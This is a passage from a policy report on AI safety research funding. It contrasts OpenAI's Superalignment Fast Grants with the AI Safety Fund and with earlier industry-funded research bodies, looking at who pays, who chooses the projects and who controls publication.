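A company can avoid most of these arrangements by making its own grants. In December 2023, two months after the AI Safety Fund's launch, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. It ran the programme with Eric Schmidt, who also contributed to the AI Safety Fund.

According to OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could get $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could get $150,000 for a year, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in the field, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline. The AI Safety Fund had a much smaller maximum grant and took most of a year to announce its second-round winners.

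OpenAI also funded research on subjects that the AI Safety Fund has mostly not funded, including how models work internally. But it chose those subjects to fit its own research. The first on its list was weak-to-strong generalization, using a weaker AI model or a person to train a stronger model. OpenAI's team was already working on this. OpenAI didn't say in its launch announcement who would judge the applications or whether it could review papers before publication.

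In May 2024, five months after the programme launched, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team behind it, left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team. Researchers still received some of the money, including the roughly $4.9 million in superalignment grants that OpenAI's nonprofit reported for 2024. Schmidt may have paid for other grants directly, and the nonprofit may have made more in later years.

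A single company can therefore move quickly and risk funding newcomers, but its grants depend on its current priorities. The conflict of interest matters less for work on a general method than for tests of the company's own models. OpenAI benefits if a researcher finds a better way to supervise AI, but it may have to delay a product if a researcher finds that its latest model can help someone make a weapon.

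### The designs side by side

HEI has the strongest protections, and the Forum could copy several of them without government money. It could bar current company employees from choosing grants, have different people choose the projects and review the results, and require a full public report from each grantee, except for details that are dangerous to publish. Getting a government to pay half would be much harder.

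| Design | Who pays | Compulsory or recurring? | Who chooses projects | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Four AI companies and several philanthropists | Voluntary, with no schedule for further payments | Meridian ran the first round; the Forum has not said who made the final choice in the second | Open release by default, but the terms of the grant agreement are unclear |
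| Health Effects Institute | The EPA and vehicle makers, with others paying for some projects | Recurring, with renewal every five years; vehicle makers had a legal duty to test emissions | A committee of scientists that the board appoints without sponsors' approval | Researchers can publish freely; HEI also publishes a full report and an independent commentary |
| Council for Tobacco Research | Cigarette companies | Voluntary and recurring until the council closed | A scientific board for ordinary grants; company lawyers had a central role in Special Projects | University grantees could publish; the court found that the companies suppressed research |
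| AI Assessment Fund (proposed) | AI companies, perhaps with philanthropists | Voluntary; 0.05% of AI capital spending, presumably every year | The fund, under an independent nonprofit | The proposal sets no rule |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | OpenAI, in partnership with Eric Schmidt | Voluntary; a single $10 million programme | OpenAI set the topics; the launch announcement names no judges | The launch announcement sets no rule |
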